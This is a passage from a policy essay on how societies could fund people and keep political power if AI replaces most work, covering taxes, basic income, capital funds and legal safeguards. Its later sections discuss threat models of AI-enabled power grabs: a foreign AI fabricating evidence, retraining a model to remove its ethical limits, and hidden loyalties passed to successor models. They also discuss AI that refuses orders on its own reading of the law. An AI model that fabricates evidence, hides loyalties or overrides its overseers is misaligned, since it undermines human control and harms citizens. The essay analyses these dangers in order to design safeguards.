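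Korinek, who was on leave at Anthropic, argued for acting early because AI may give societies only a few years to adapt, whereas steam, electricity and computers each gave them decades. He said that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gave a different reason in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). He wants people to make these choices democratically, because leaving them to the market could exclude most citizens from the benefits.

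Noah Smith refused to sign the statement because it doesn't name a single policy, so his signature could lend support to whatever its organisers proposed later. In *Why I didn't sign the "We Must Act Now" statement (yet)*, on his blog Noahpinion, he particularly objects to the idea of steering AI towards helping workers instead of replacing them. He suspects that Acemoglu, who has long advocated this, had it added to the text. Smith thinks inventors can't tell whether a technology will help workers or replace them. James Watt could not have foreseen most uses of the steam engine, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton wrongly predicted in 2016 that AI would soon replace radiologists. A committee that tried to choose between kinds of AI might therefore harm the workers it meant to protect.

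This is a strong objection to steering but a weaker one to preparing, because a government can make it easier to pay people who lose their jobs without knowing which inventions will replace workers. Smith also argues that doing nothing may be right because American employment has hardly changed since ChatGPT came out. But in Esposito and Zhang's model, payroll statistics would look almost the same at this stage whether AI was gradually replacing workers or having no effect. A government that waited for a clear fall in employment could use up most of the time it had to prepare.

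Early action can still prepare people for the wrong future. In 2014 England made computing, including programming, compulsory in schools from the age of five. The first children taught it from that age turned 17 around 2026, when American firms were already hiring fewer young programmers. The lessons may be useful in other ways, but a government that had based its whole employment policy on programming would have made a serious mistake.

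Governments could lower this risk by passing some measures in advance that would take effect only if the labour market deteriorated in a specified way. Legislators would then finish the slow work of drafting and debating early, and little would be lost if a measure was never needed. Choosing the trigger would be the hard part, because average pay, the obvious candidate, would probably fall too late.

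## How could people live without wages?

People without wages would need an income from the state, from property or from the companies that own AI. An economy in which machines did nearly all the work could probably produce enough for everyone. But many states raise most of their money by taxing work, so they could lose revenue just as more people needed support.

### Taxes that depend on jobs

In the United States, personal income tax supplied 39.9% of all tax revenue in 2023 and social insurance taxes another 24%, according to the Tax Foundation. In Germany these taxes supply about two-thirds. Some of this money comes from income tax on investments and pensions rather than on work (OECD, 2025). If three-quarters of American income tax comes from work, labour supplies about 54% of tax revenue. The share for the EU as a whole was similar, at 51.2% in 2023, according to the European Commission's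 *Data on Taxation Trends*. European governments have recently come to rely on labour even more. The European Commission's *Annual Report on Taxation 2026* (2026) attributes the latest rise in EU tax revenue, to 39.4% of GDP, mainly to taxes on work.

When a firm replaces a worker with software, the state loses the tax on that worker's wages. Enache puts tax at 46.6% of the cost of employing someone in Germany, so the state gets €466 of every €1,000 an employer spends on a worker. Suppose the employer buys foreign software for €300 instead and keeps the other €700 as profit. If that profit is taxed at 30%, the state gets €210, and it may have to pay the worker unemployment benefit as well.

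Higher taxes on the remaining wages could not make up the difference for long. The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, work out the most that a tax on labour could ever raise, as a share of output:

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{Y} = \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of income that goes to capital, and $\varepsilon$ measures how much less people work when the tax rises. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and labour's share of income is 60%, the limit is 46% of output. If labour's share falls to 10%, the limit is 9.5%, however high the tax rate. American governments collected about 25.5% of GDP in 2024, according to EconoFact.

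Tax revenue could still hold up in dollars if output grew fast enough to make up for labour's smaller share of income. The state would be in the most trouble if wages collapsed before output had grown much.

### Insurance for displaced workers

Unemployment insurance would be the smallest change to existing welfare systems. It pays people part of their old wage for a limited time while they retrain or look for work. In *AI is coming. Prepare for the worst*, Wiltshire and Chang of the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, suggest that Australia consider it. They think mass unemployment is unlikely but worth planning for. They also mention Denmark, where firms can dismiss people easily but the state supports and retrains them generously. Their other suggestions include a shorter working week, training accounts that people could use throughout their careers, and earlier access to pension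 savings.

Such schemes work well when most people have jobs. Suppose the insurance pays 60% of a lost wage and everyone earns the same. If 5% of workers are unemployed, a levy of about 3% on everyone else's wages covers the cost. The levy has to rise to 26% if 30% are unemployed, and to 90% if 60% are. Opening up pension savings helps somebody through a bad year, but a person who will never earn a wage again needs those savings to live on.

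Jackson and Kanik's model suggests that, in the early years, a tax on the engineers who build AI could support workers whose wages AI has lowered. To keep those workers at their old standard of living, the tax rate would first rise and then fall, because the engineers would eventually be so rich that a small part of their pay would be enough. The rate would have to keep rising if the workers were to get an equal share of the growth. Jackson and Kanik also find that if one company had a monopoly on AI, its profits would at first be too small to compensate the people it displaced. A government that planned to wait for AI profits would therefore have little to offer the first people who needed help.

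### The cost of a basic income

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Andrew Yang, who sought the Democratic nomination for US president in 2020, proposed $1,000 a month for every American adult because he expected automation to destroy millions of jobs.

The United States has about 270 million adults, so paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost $3.2 trillion. That is about 10% of a GDP of roughly $32 trillion, or two-fifths of what American governments collect in tax. If GDP doubled after inflation, a payment with the same purchasing power would cost about 5% of GDP. Alternatively, the government could keep spending 10% and pay each adult $24,000.

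Yang's payment of $12,000 a year would prevent much destitution, but it would be a poor replacement for a salary. The official poverty line for an American living alone is about $16,000 a year, and the median full-time worker earns more than $60,000. A couple who had each earned the median would have to live on $24,000, probably while paying a mortgage based on their old salaries.

### What happened when people received cash

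The research organisation OpenResearch ran one of the largest American trials of this idea, partly with money from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Starting in late 2020, it paid 1,000 randomly chosen people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. Another 2,000 people received $50 a month for comparison.

In the latest version of their results, the economist Eva Vivalt and her colleagues report that the payments made people about 4 percentage points less likely to work and reduced their work by one to two hours a week. Recipients' other income fell by roughly $2,000 a year. Since they were receiving $11,400 a year more than the comparison group, that was a drop of about 18 cents for each extra dollar. They spent most of the time they gained on leisure. Their stress and mental health improved in the first year, but the improvement had disappeared by the second.

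Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied Alaska's yearly oil dividend by comparing the state with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the payments began. The share of Alaskans with jobs did not fall, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. The dividend may have led some people to work less while creating jobs for others, because residents spent much of it in local shops and restaurants. The dividend is also small, at $1,000 in 2025.

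In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly is paying every adult in some villages about $22.50 a month for 12 years. Researchers found that after two years, people were working about as much as before, though some had left paid jobs to start small businesses.

These trials are good evidence against the fear that people would stop working as soon as they received free money, but they provide very little evidence about a world without jobs. The Americans in the OpenResearch trial came from households earning about $30,000 a year on average, so most were adding the payments to a wage. They also knew the money would stop after three years, which gave them a reason to stay employed. The Alaskan shops and Kenyan businesses could grow only because customers still wanted what people made and sold.

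The trials mainly tested whether people would choose to work less, which would hardly matter if nobody wanted to hire them. It would matter much more whether people could live on the payment alone for decades, and what would happen to rents if everyone received it. A trial that pays 1,000 people scattered across two states can't affect rents, and it doesn't have to raise trillions of dollars in tax.

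### Which taxes could pay for it?

Korinek and Lockwood recommend shifting from taxes on work to taxes on consumption. They prefer consumption taxes to taxes on returns from capital, which penalise people for waiting to spend their money. Suppose someone saves $100 for 30 years at 5% a year. Without tax, it grows to $432. If the state takes 40% of the return each year, it grows to only $243. The tax cuts what the saver can buy in 30 years by 44% but doesn't change what they could buy today. A constant tax on consumption reduces both by the same proportion, so it gives the saver no reason to spend the money sooner.

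Consumption makes up about two-thirds of American GDP, so Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a consumption tax of 37.5% could replace every existing tax. By the same method, funding a $12,000 payment to each adult as well would raise the rate to about 53% today, or 45% after GDP had doubled. Such taxes normally take a larger share of income from poor people, who spend more of what they earn, but an equal payment to everyone more than reverses this. At a rate of 50%, someone who bought $24,000 worth of goods would pay $12,000 in tax and get it all back, while someone who bought ten times as much would pay $120,000 and get back the same $12,000. The tax would be hard on people who had already saved for retirement, because they paid tax when they earned the money and would pay again when they spent it.

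Most rich countries could raise an existing value-added tax, but the United States has no national one. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, observes that major economic shifts prompted earlier inventions in public finance, such as the modern income tax, and that some of them came late.

Every tax discourages something, and companies and their customers will look for ways around it:

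| Tax | What it discourages | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | Buying things that people could make or do for themselves | Spend abroad, or put private purchases through a business |
| Income from capital | Saving and investing | Move profits or new factories to a low-tax country |
| Computing power or robots | Building data centres and buying machines | Build them in another country |
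| AI tokens | Buying AI services | Under-report use, or run a free model on one's own computers |
| Land and monopoly profits | Very little | Make them look like ordinary returns on investment |

Taxes on land and monopoly profits look the most attractive, because land cannot move away and a monopolist would still want to do business after paying the tax. But they may not raise enough. Income from natural resources, including land, is at most about 5% of world income. Even if the American share were that high and the government took all of it, the money would only just cover a $12,000 basic income after GDP had doubled. Taxing land alone is also hard in practice, because it requires separating the value of a field from the value of its irrigation system.

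A consumption tax would raise too little if AI companies reinvested nearly everything they earned, because people would then consume only a tiny part of what the economy produced. Korinek and Lockwood would instead tax the companies' capital directly. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4% a year. A company with $10 trillion of chips, robots and power stations would pay about $400 billion a year in tax. The rate depends on the model's assumptions, and other reasonable ones give 11%.

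They advise against taxing computing power or robots before then, because taxing the machines firms use makes everything more expensive to produce. Taxing AI services that consumers buy does less damage.

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make the most detailed proposal of this kind, a percentage surcharge on the tokens that AI companies bill to customers. The cloud company that runs the chips would keep its own count of tokens, so the tax authority could check what the AI company reported. If the count could not be verified, the authority would charge a standard amount for that type of model, much as Norway has used standard prices to tax oil companies. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues accept that only this last step would work today. Outsiders can't see the hidden tokens that a model uses for reasoning, and they may not notice if a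 company substitutes a cheaper model for the one it claims to run. A firm that ran a free model on its own computers would escape the tax unless governments kept track of advanced chips.

They prefer a tax on tokens to one on computing operations, because an operations tax would halve if a model produced the same website with half as many operations. But their token tax is a percentage surcharge on the bill, so it would also halve if the company passed on the saving by halving its price.

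A token tax would also raise little. Irwin and colleagues, like Korinek and Lockwood, would exempt businesses, so an insurer that replaced its claims adjusters with AI would pay no token tax. If American consumers spent $100 billion a year on AI services, a 10% tax would bring in $10 billion, or 0.3% of the cost of giving every adult $12,000. Extending the tax to businesses would raise far more, but it would discourage them from using AI where it made them more productive.

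### Owning part of the machines

If income goes to the owners of machines, people could live on it by becoming owners. The state could hold shares for everyone in a public fund, or give each person shares of their own, which Korinek and Lockwood call universal basic capital. Either would work partly as insurance, because the shares would probably pay much more if AI replaced most people's work. If AI fell short of expectations, the shares would pay modest returns, but most people would still have wages.

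The difficulty is the amount of capital required. Even Norway, with its huge oil fund, aims to spend only about 3% of the fund a year, which is the return it expects after inflation. That comes to about $9,000 a person, and it goes into the state budget rather than to Norwegians as cash. Alaska's fund is worth a little over $100,000 per resident. The state withdraws about $5,000 per resident a year and spends most of it on public services, so the dividend is much smaller.

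An American fund earning 3% would need $108 trillion to pay every adult $12,000 a year. If AI raised returns to 10%, $32 trillion, about one year's GDP, would be enough. The government would have to buy shares at prices that already reflected other investors' hopes for AI, so it would make an unusual gain only if AI turned out more profitable than those investors expected.

The United States has begun giving people capital on a very small scale, by putting $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born between 2025 and 2028. If the money grows by 5% a year after inflation, it will be worth about $2,400 when the child turns 18. She would need $240,000 to live on $12,000 a year at the same rate of return.

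In 2021 Altman proposed a way to build a public fund without buying shares. Each year, large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their value, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. If the fund kept all the shares, it would own about 40% of each company after 20 years. Companies could avoid the levy by staying below its size threshold, splitting up or moving abroad.

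*The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise, before they become rich, to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In its illustrative schedule, a company gives away nothing on profits up to 0.1% of the world's annual output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything beyond that. World output is about $120 trillion, so a company with $2.4 trillion in profit would give away about $250 billion, or $30 for each person on Earth if shared equally. A company whose profits reached a fifth of world output would give away about $8 trillion, or $1,000 per person.

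Signing early costs a company little, because it will probably never make such profits. But a company that did make them would want to get out of the promise. It could move the profitable business to an affiliate that had not signed, or reinvest so heavily that it never reported a large profit. OpenAI made a comparable commitment in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything beyond that to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it removed the cap and gave the non-profit about a quarter of the company's shares instead. Those shares may be worth a great deal, but the episode shows that a company can renegotiate a promise about future riches once they seem likely. A windfall clause would be more dependable if outsiders could enforce it in court.

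### Would a few owners end up with everything?

Wealth is already much more concentrated than income. In the United States, about a quarter of people have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% own no shares. For many others, a house is their main asset. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel think houses would be a poor substitute for shares in an automated economy, because an ordinary house in Kansas City doesn't help build robots or data centres.

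The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because rich people save more and get better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A workshop with ten workers has little use for its thousandth hammer, so when rich people built up capital, returns fell and wages rose. If robots could use the hammers, building up capital would no longer have these effects. Wealth would keep flowing to the people who started rich and saved most, and a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back.

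Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep worldwide tax on capital would be "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily. About half of the money people leave behind is left unspent because they died sooner than they had planned for, so taxing inheritances would do less to discourage saving than other taxes on capital would.

The tax would have to cover most of the world because investors could otherwise move their money to countries without it. If returns were 5% a year and investors put all their new money into the lower-tax of two equally rich countries, that country would have twice as much capital as the other in about a decade. With returns of 100%, it would take less than a year. Robot factories also wouldn't need an educated local workforce, so they could be built almost anywhere.

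The economist Brian Albrecht doubts both the forecast and the remedy. Capital's share of income could rise from 40% to 70% and then stop, as Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, points out. For labour's share to fall to zero, either people must be useless at everything or the return on new machines must stay high however many there are. He thinks rapid progress could itself prevent the second outcome. If AI chips lose 30% of their value each year because better ones come out, and investors want another 3% for waiting, then new chips must earn at least 33% a year for ever. (On the other hand, the progress that makes old chips obsolete also means that each dollar buys more computing, which would help capital to keep growing.)

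Albrecht's objection to the tax is stronger. As long as people and machines work together, a tax that discourages investment leaves workers with fewer machines and lower wages. A worldwide agreement would not prevent this, because investors who couldn't move their money could still spend it instead of investing it. Albrecht assumes that savers will accept no less than a fixed return after tax. That may be roughly true over decades, but it is much less convincing over a few years, because existing data centres can't easily be turned back into cash.

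The argument is also much weaker after full automation, when the tax would slow growth but there would be hardly any wages left to lower. So a heavy tax on capital could be a mistake early in the transition but necessary at the end. A consumption tax avoids some of this conflict. In an addition to their essay, Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the money shared equally, would not discourage saving. It would spread income, but a few people would still own the capital and hold the power that comes with it.

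### Countries that own little AI

Poor countries have grown quickly over the past 75 years partly because they had many workers whom foreign machines and methods could make more productive. If machines no longer needed workers, Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up growth to slow or stop. Each country's income would then depend mostly on how much capital it already had. Oil or minerals might help a few countries, but natural resources earn only a small part of world income, and foreigners own many of the deposits, including about half of those in South Africa.

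The Philippines could lose its wages and its tax base to foreign companies. About 1.8 million Filipinos work in call centres and other outsourced services, which earned about $38 billion in 2024. If an American bank replaced a Manila call centre with AI, the savings would go to the bank, its customers and an AI company, all of which would most likely be American.

Irwin and colleagues argue that a token tax would help such countries, because they could tax AI where customers use it even if the chips were elsewhere. The Philippines could then tax AI that Filipinos bought for themselves, but the bank would be billed for its tokens in the United States, so the tax would recover none of the revenue lost with the call centre. Even taxing local use could be risky for a small country. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies, and Irwin and colleagues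 suggest that countries act together to make such threats less effective.

A country without AI companies can also buy shares in foreign ones. Norway invests its oil fund entirely abroad, including in American technology companies. But if a country without oil saved 2% of national income every year for a decade, as in the earlier example, spending 3% of the resulting fund each year would add only 0.7% to people's incomes.

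Most poor countries would therefore depend on money from richer ones. Official aid was about $212 billion in 2024, or roughly $30 for each person outside the donor countries. A basic income that the United States could easily afford would not help a call-centre worker in Manila unless Americans agreed to pay her too.

### Life without work

Lost income only partly explains why unemployment is bad for people. In 1930 the textile factory that supported the Austrian village of Marienthal closed. The sociologists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that the villagers borrowed only about half as many library books as before, although they had more time to read. Many of the men lost track of time. More recently, Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined hundreds of studies and found signs of psychological distress in 34% of unemployed people, compared with 16% of those with jobs. Some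 people lose their jobs because they are already unwell, but studies that follow the same people over time find that losing a job makes distress worse.

Unemployed people usually lose their income, their routine and some of their self-respect all at once. To separate the effects of money and work, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues ran an experiment in a refugee camp in Bangladesh. They randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees, who had few chances of ordinary employment, to receive paid work, the same amount of money without work, or only a small fee. The work considerably improved mental health, while the money alone did not. About two-thirds of the workers were willing to work another week without pay. Few other experiments come as close to a world without jobs, though people who have fled their country and can't leave a camp may have a greater need than most for something to do.

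Part of the harm of unemployment seems to come from people feeling that they ought to be working. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb studied Germans who went straight from long-term unemployment into retirement. Their daily lives hardly changed, yet they became much more satisfied. They no longer had to look for a job, and nobody expected them to have one. If almost everyone were out of work, the shame might fade in the same way, but people might still need routine, company and a sense of being useful.

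Some economists have therefore asked whether governments should pay people only if they work. Korinek and Megan Juelfs, cited by Korinek and Lockwood, conclude that this makes sense only if work benefits people in ways they don't foresee, or benefits others, for example by keeping society stable. Otherwise people would be better off getting the same money and choosing whether to work. The refugees' willingness to work without pay suggests that some people do recognise how work benefits them and would choose it if someone offered it.

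In 2020 the local employment service offered a job to every long-term unemployed person in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. Participants did useful work such as carpentry, gardening and renovating buildings. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that they became more financially secure, had more structure in their days and felt more included, though their physical health did not change. These results are encouraging, but we cannot tell from them whether such jobs would do people as much good if everyone knew that a machine could have done the work better.

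## How could people keep political power if their work were not needed?

People whose work was not needed could keep political power if nobody could command enough machines to override everyone else. Laws alone would not guarantee this. Laws work today partly because a ruler who breaks them needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, any of whom might refuse. Most proposed safeguards try to replace this check, for example with machines that reject unlawful orders or computers that ordinary people own.

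### An income that someone else controls

Alaska's oil dividend shows how easily a government can cut an income that it grants. In 2016, after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the veto because the dividend depended on the yearly budget like any other spending. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who had promised to pay the full amount, but the 2025 dividend was even smaller than the 2016 payment.

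Most Alaskans also had wages. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told 80,000 Hours what might happen if people depended entirely on government payments. They could get richer only by persuading the government to give their group more, so many would feel forced to become full-time activists. Governments would then have a reason to shut them out of politics. A company that paid people an income would have the same power over them and would not have to face elections.

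Drago and Laine suggest that constitutions could oblige governments to meet people's basic needs. That would stop a governor from cutting the payment in an ordinary budget, but only if somebody could make the government obey the courts. Every other safeguard would also need somebody to enforce it, and it is unclear who could do so once people could no longer get their way by striking or refusing orders.

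### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

A soldier has a duty to refuse a clearly unlawful order. Fisher wants any AI that a government uses to have the same duty, and would make it unconstitutional to build human-level AI that does not respect the constitution as the courts interpret it.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates a broader proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when these would serve the people they work for. The argument draws on the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others. That law developed on the assumption that agents have their own duty to obey the law, which stops clients from profiting by having somebody else do the harm. An accountant, for example, can't excuse a fraud by saying that her client asked for it. If AI agents had no such duty, a client could have one commit the same fraud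 without needing an accountant who might object.

This safeguard could still work after people lost their leverage, because the machines that replaced them would refuse orders in their place. But Fisher shows in two short stories how a ruler might get round it. In one, a president tells the FBI's AI to build a case against his opponents by any means, and it refuses. He then claims to suspect his main rival of working with a foreign enemy, while a foreign AI fabricates the evidence, and the FBI's AI opens an investigation. The second order looks lawful, so checking its legality is not enough to stop him. In the other story, a general, complaining that his AI keeps refusing orders, threatens the company that made it. The few people able to retrain the model remove its ethical limits, and nobody else notices.

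A real dispute began in a similar way in early 2026, when the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. But a government can take its business to a competitor, so one company's refusal is weak protection. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude also directs the model not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. It is one of the few company policies aimed directly at this danger, but it covers only Anthropic's general-purpose models, and Anthropic can rewrite it.

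Making AI systems obey the law would not be enough to protect people's political power. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI does them much faster or on a much larger scale. A police officer may follow a car through public streets for an afternoon. If an AI system followed every car in the country, it might not break any law written with police officers in mind, but nobody could drive to a protest unnoticed.

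The paper considers both changing the law and designing AI to follow its spirit as well as its letter. The second option would give machines a lot of discretion. An AI that refused orders because it thought they violated the spirit of the law would be exercising political power, so courts would need a quick way to overrule it. And if a ruling party passed a valid law postponing an election, machines that followed the law would help enforce it.

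### Dividing the command of AI

Machines' refusal is more reliable if nobody can secretly retrain them. In their report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson and his co-authors recommend that several institutions share access to the most capable systems and that outsiders check models for hidden loyalties.

Fisher describes an American version. Congress would have as much computing power as the executive branch. Its AI would review everything the executive branch's AI systems did, including their reasoning, and pass anything suspicious to a small committee of senators. Most of the material would stay sealed to protect military secrets. If the committee found a serious abuse, Congress could quickly stop paying for the executive branch's computing.

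Congress now relies partly on inspectors general, officials inside federal agencies who report misconduct. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. AI inspectors that answered to Congress would be harder to remove.

Stopping payments would be less reliable. It would work only if the companies running the data centres obeyed Congress rather than a president who could send in the police, and a Congress controlled by the president's party might not want to act. A stronger safeguard would make permission expire unless it was renewed. Under the US constitution, the army's funding already lapses unless Congress renews it at least every two years. An automated army could be built to stop working unless Congress and the courts each supplied a new digital key every month. Either could then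 stop a would-be dictator by not supplying its key. But an enemy who destroyed or blocked the keys could disarm the country, so the army would need spares, and each spare would increase the risk of theft.

A model with a hidden loyalty could also pass it on to the successors it helps to build. Fisher proposes that people audit the first generation while humans still do much of the building. Trusted models would then check later ones, and models from different companies would check one another. If each of three models had an independent 5% chance of secretly serving somebody, the chance that all three did would be 1 in 8,000. But companies that train on similar data or hire the same contractors could share the same weakness, which would make the real risk much higher. The audits would also need to start soon, because AI already leads part of the research at Anthropic.

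### Decisions that the law could keep for people

Elections are the easiest part of politics to keep under human control. In 2009 Germany's constitutional court ruled against the country's voting machines because citizens could not check the count without specialist knowledge. Germans vote on paper, and volunteers count the ballots. A machine would be faster, but anyone can watch a hand count, including people with no job or technical training, and the result doesn't depend on who controls the software.

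Drago and Laine want courts and legislatures to work faster, because a government with AI could otherwise complete an illegal action before anyone could stop it. Suppose its AI issued 10,000 detention orders in a day, and a judge needed an hour to consider each one. A hundred judges working eight hours a day would take 12 and a half days. The state could let AI decide the cases, or it could forbid any detention until a human judge had approved it. Requiring a judge's approval keeps people in charge, because the government has to wait for a ruling before it can detain anyone. It would also let some dangerous people stay free for up to two weeks.

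Armies need to react quickly mainly when fighting other armies. A country could let AI aim its air defences while requiring human officers to authorise any use of armed machines against its own citizens. Policing a demonstration rarely depends on split-second decisions, so this rule would barely weaken the country's military. Some human soldiers and police would have to keep physical control of the machines to enforce it, for example by guarding the ammunition. If the rule existed only in software, whoever controlled the software could remove it.

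Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or serving as company directors or executives. This would stop an AI system from building up its own wealth, but a human director could still sign whatever it proposed. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that limits like these will mostly be stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it.

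### Advisers and computers of one's own

Personal AI could make it harder for a government to mislead people. Fisher imagines an assistant that reads speeches, court rulings and company disclosures for its owner and points out contradictions. Drago and Laine suggest using AI to work out which companies lobbied for a bill and what changes they probably wanted.

An AI adviser is only useful if it is on the user's side. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) cites a paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues that calls for "agent advocates" instead of "platform agents". An adviser that earned commission from an insurer might recommend that insurer's policies, and one whose maker needed a state licence might play down a government scandal. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that governments might keep fully obedient AI for themselves and leave everyone else with "hobbled civilian versions". Almost everyone would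 want an adviser to refuse to help with a bomb, but a government could use the same controls to stop it from helping to organise a protest.

A model that runs on a person's own computer would be much harder to tamper with, so Fisher wants open-source AI whose training data and methods anyone can inspect. But Fisher accepts that it should be weaker than the best private models, since the strongest could help somebody make weapons or break into secure computers. Citizens would then have AI good enough to check a budget but probably not to outwit a security service. Drago and Laine propose defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and monitoring sewage for new diseases, which would make powerful AI less dangerous to share and give governments less reason to restrict it.

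Price could also keep people from using good AI. As Drago and Laine note, software that did a skilled job for $20,000 a year would be cheap for an employer but too expensive for most of the people it replaced. Fisher proposes guaranteeing every citizen an amount of computing power that they could never give up permanently, just as people can work for an employer but can't sell themselves into slavery. Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when the government gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies, shows why a ban on permanent sale matters. Many people sold their vouchers straight away for very little, and a few businessmen ended up owning much of Russian industry.

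A right to computing could restore something like the right to strike. If citizens owned a third of a country's computing power and rented it to companies, they could threaten to withhold it. But a government could seize chips in a data centre, which it could not do with strikers' skills. Chips spread across millions of homes would be harder to seize, though less efficient to run.

People would also have to act together, and good advice may not be enough to get them to do so. Duvenaud compares the problem to a world war that everyone can see coming but fails to prevent.

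### AI that assists workers

Governments could try to preserve people's existing leverage by keeping human work valuable for longer. Erik Brynjolfsson argued in 2022 that AI designed to imitate people takes away their bargaining power, while AI that lets them do new things leaves them able to demand a share of the gains. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% but software and equipment at about 5%.

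Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and software that could do her job costs $55,000. With a 25% tax on labour and a 5% tax on software, she would cost her employer $62,500 and the software would cost $57,750. The employer would replace her even though she is cheaper before tax. With a 15% tax on both, she would cost $57,500 and the software $63,250, so she would keep her job.

Governments could also steer developers through what they buy. A health service choosing diagnostic software could test how well nurses diagnose patients using the software, instead of how well the software does alone. Developers would then have a large customer for tools that explain their reasoning and leave the decision to the nurse.

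But AI that assists workers tends to end up replacing them. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer service workers who received suggestions from AI as they typed. With these suggestions, the workers resolved about 15% more problems an hour. New recruits gained most, because the software had learned from the best workers' conversations. But developers need much the same records to automate the job, and young people's employment in customer service has since fallen.

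Drago and Laine, who support building AI that assists people, admit that this would not be a permanent solution. They want it to give more people time to acquire businesses, savings and political influence. In April 2025 they calculated from METR's figures that it would be almost seven years before AI could complete tasks that take a person a month, with an 80% success rate. At the faster pace that forecasters have since estimated, AI would reach that point in about four years, in 2029. Drago and Laine also pointed to the success of Cursor, a programming tool that kept the programmer in charge, but Cursor has since added agents that can finish whole tasks on their own.

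Subsidies could not delay replacement for long either. If the price of the software in the example fell to $5,000, the government would have to pay the employer more than $50,000 a year to keep the worker. She would in effect be living on a state income again, which the state could withdraw.

### What the law covers in 2026

The most prominent new law on human authority over AI is California's No Robo Bosses Act, which deals with dismissals and which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, from July 2027 employers will not be able to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision using the system's data or other evidence. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of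 software that identifies an employee as often absent. If the reviewer finds that she was on protected leave, the employer can't use the result against her.

The law could still allow superficial reviews, because it does not define "primarily relies" and a reviewer can corroborate a decision more or less carefully. If software flagged 200 people a month at a large company, one manager could review every case in about 17 hours by spending five minutes on each. Investigating each case for two hours would take 400 hours, which is more than two full-time employees work in a month.

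Newsom had vetoed a broader version in 2025, complaining that it burdened businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). That bill also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Leaving these out of the narrower version matters because AI has so far hurt job applicants and contractors more than permanent staff.

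The Act gives workers a little political protection. It covers public as well as private employers, and it forbids them from using AI to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights, for example by joining a union, and then punishing those workers. But an employer can still replace a whole department as long as a person makes the decision. The state's labour commissioner, its attorney general and local prosecutors are responsible for enforcing the Act, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026), so it will protect people only while those officials are able and willing to enforce it.

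Other rules leave similar gaps. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* describes another new Californian law that stops hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. Since 2018, European data protection law has given people some protection against important decisions made solely by software. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of many risky systems, but it exempts military ones. American defence policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the government can change it without a new law. None of these rules limits how much of an army or a government one person may control through AI.

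### Measuring human influence

Because rising incomes could hide a loss of influence, *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes tracking how much influence people have in the economy, culture and politics. Some of its suggestions are easier to measure than others:

| Possible indicator | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| AI's share of national income, counted separately from labour and other capital | Hard to separate from the income of the people and machines that work with it |
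| Money that AI systems spend without human approval | Approval may be automatic |
| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Directors may claim AI's decisions as their own |
| Complexity of new laws | Laws were complicated before AI |
| AI's role in the police, courts and lobbying | Governments and companies may keep it secret |

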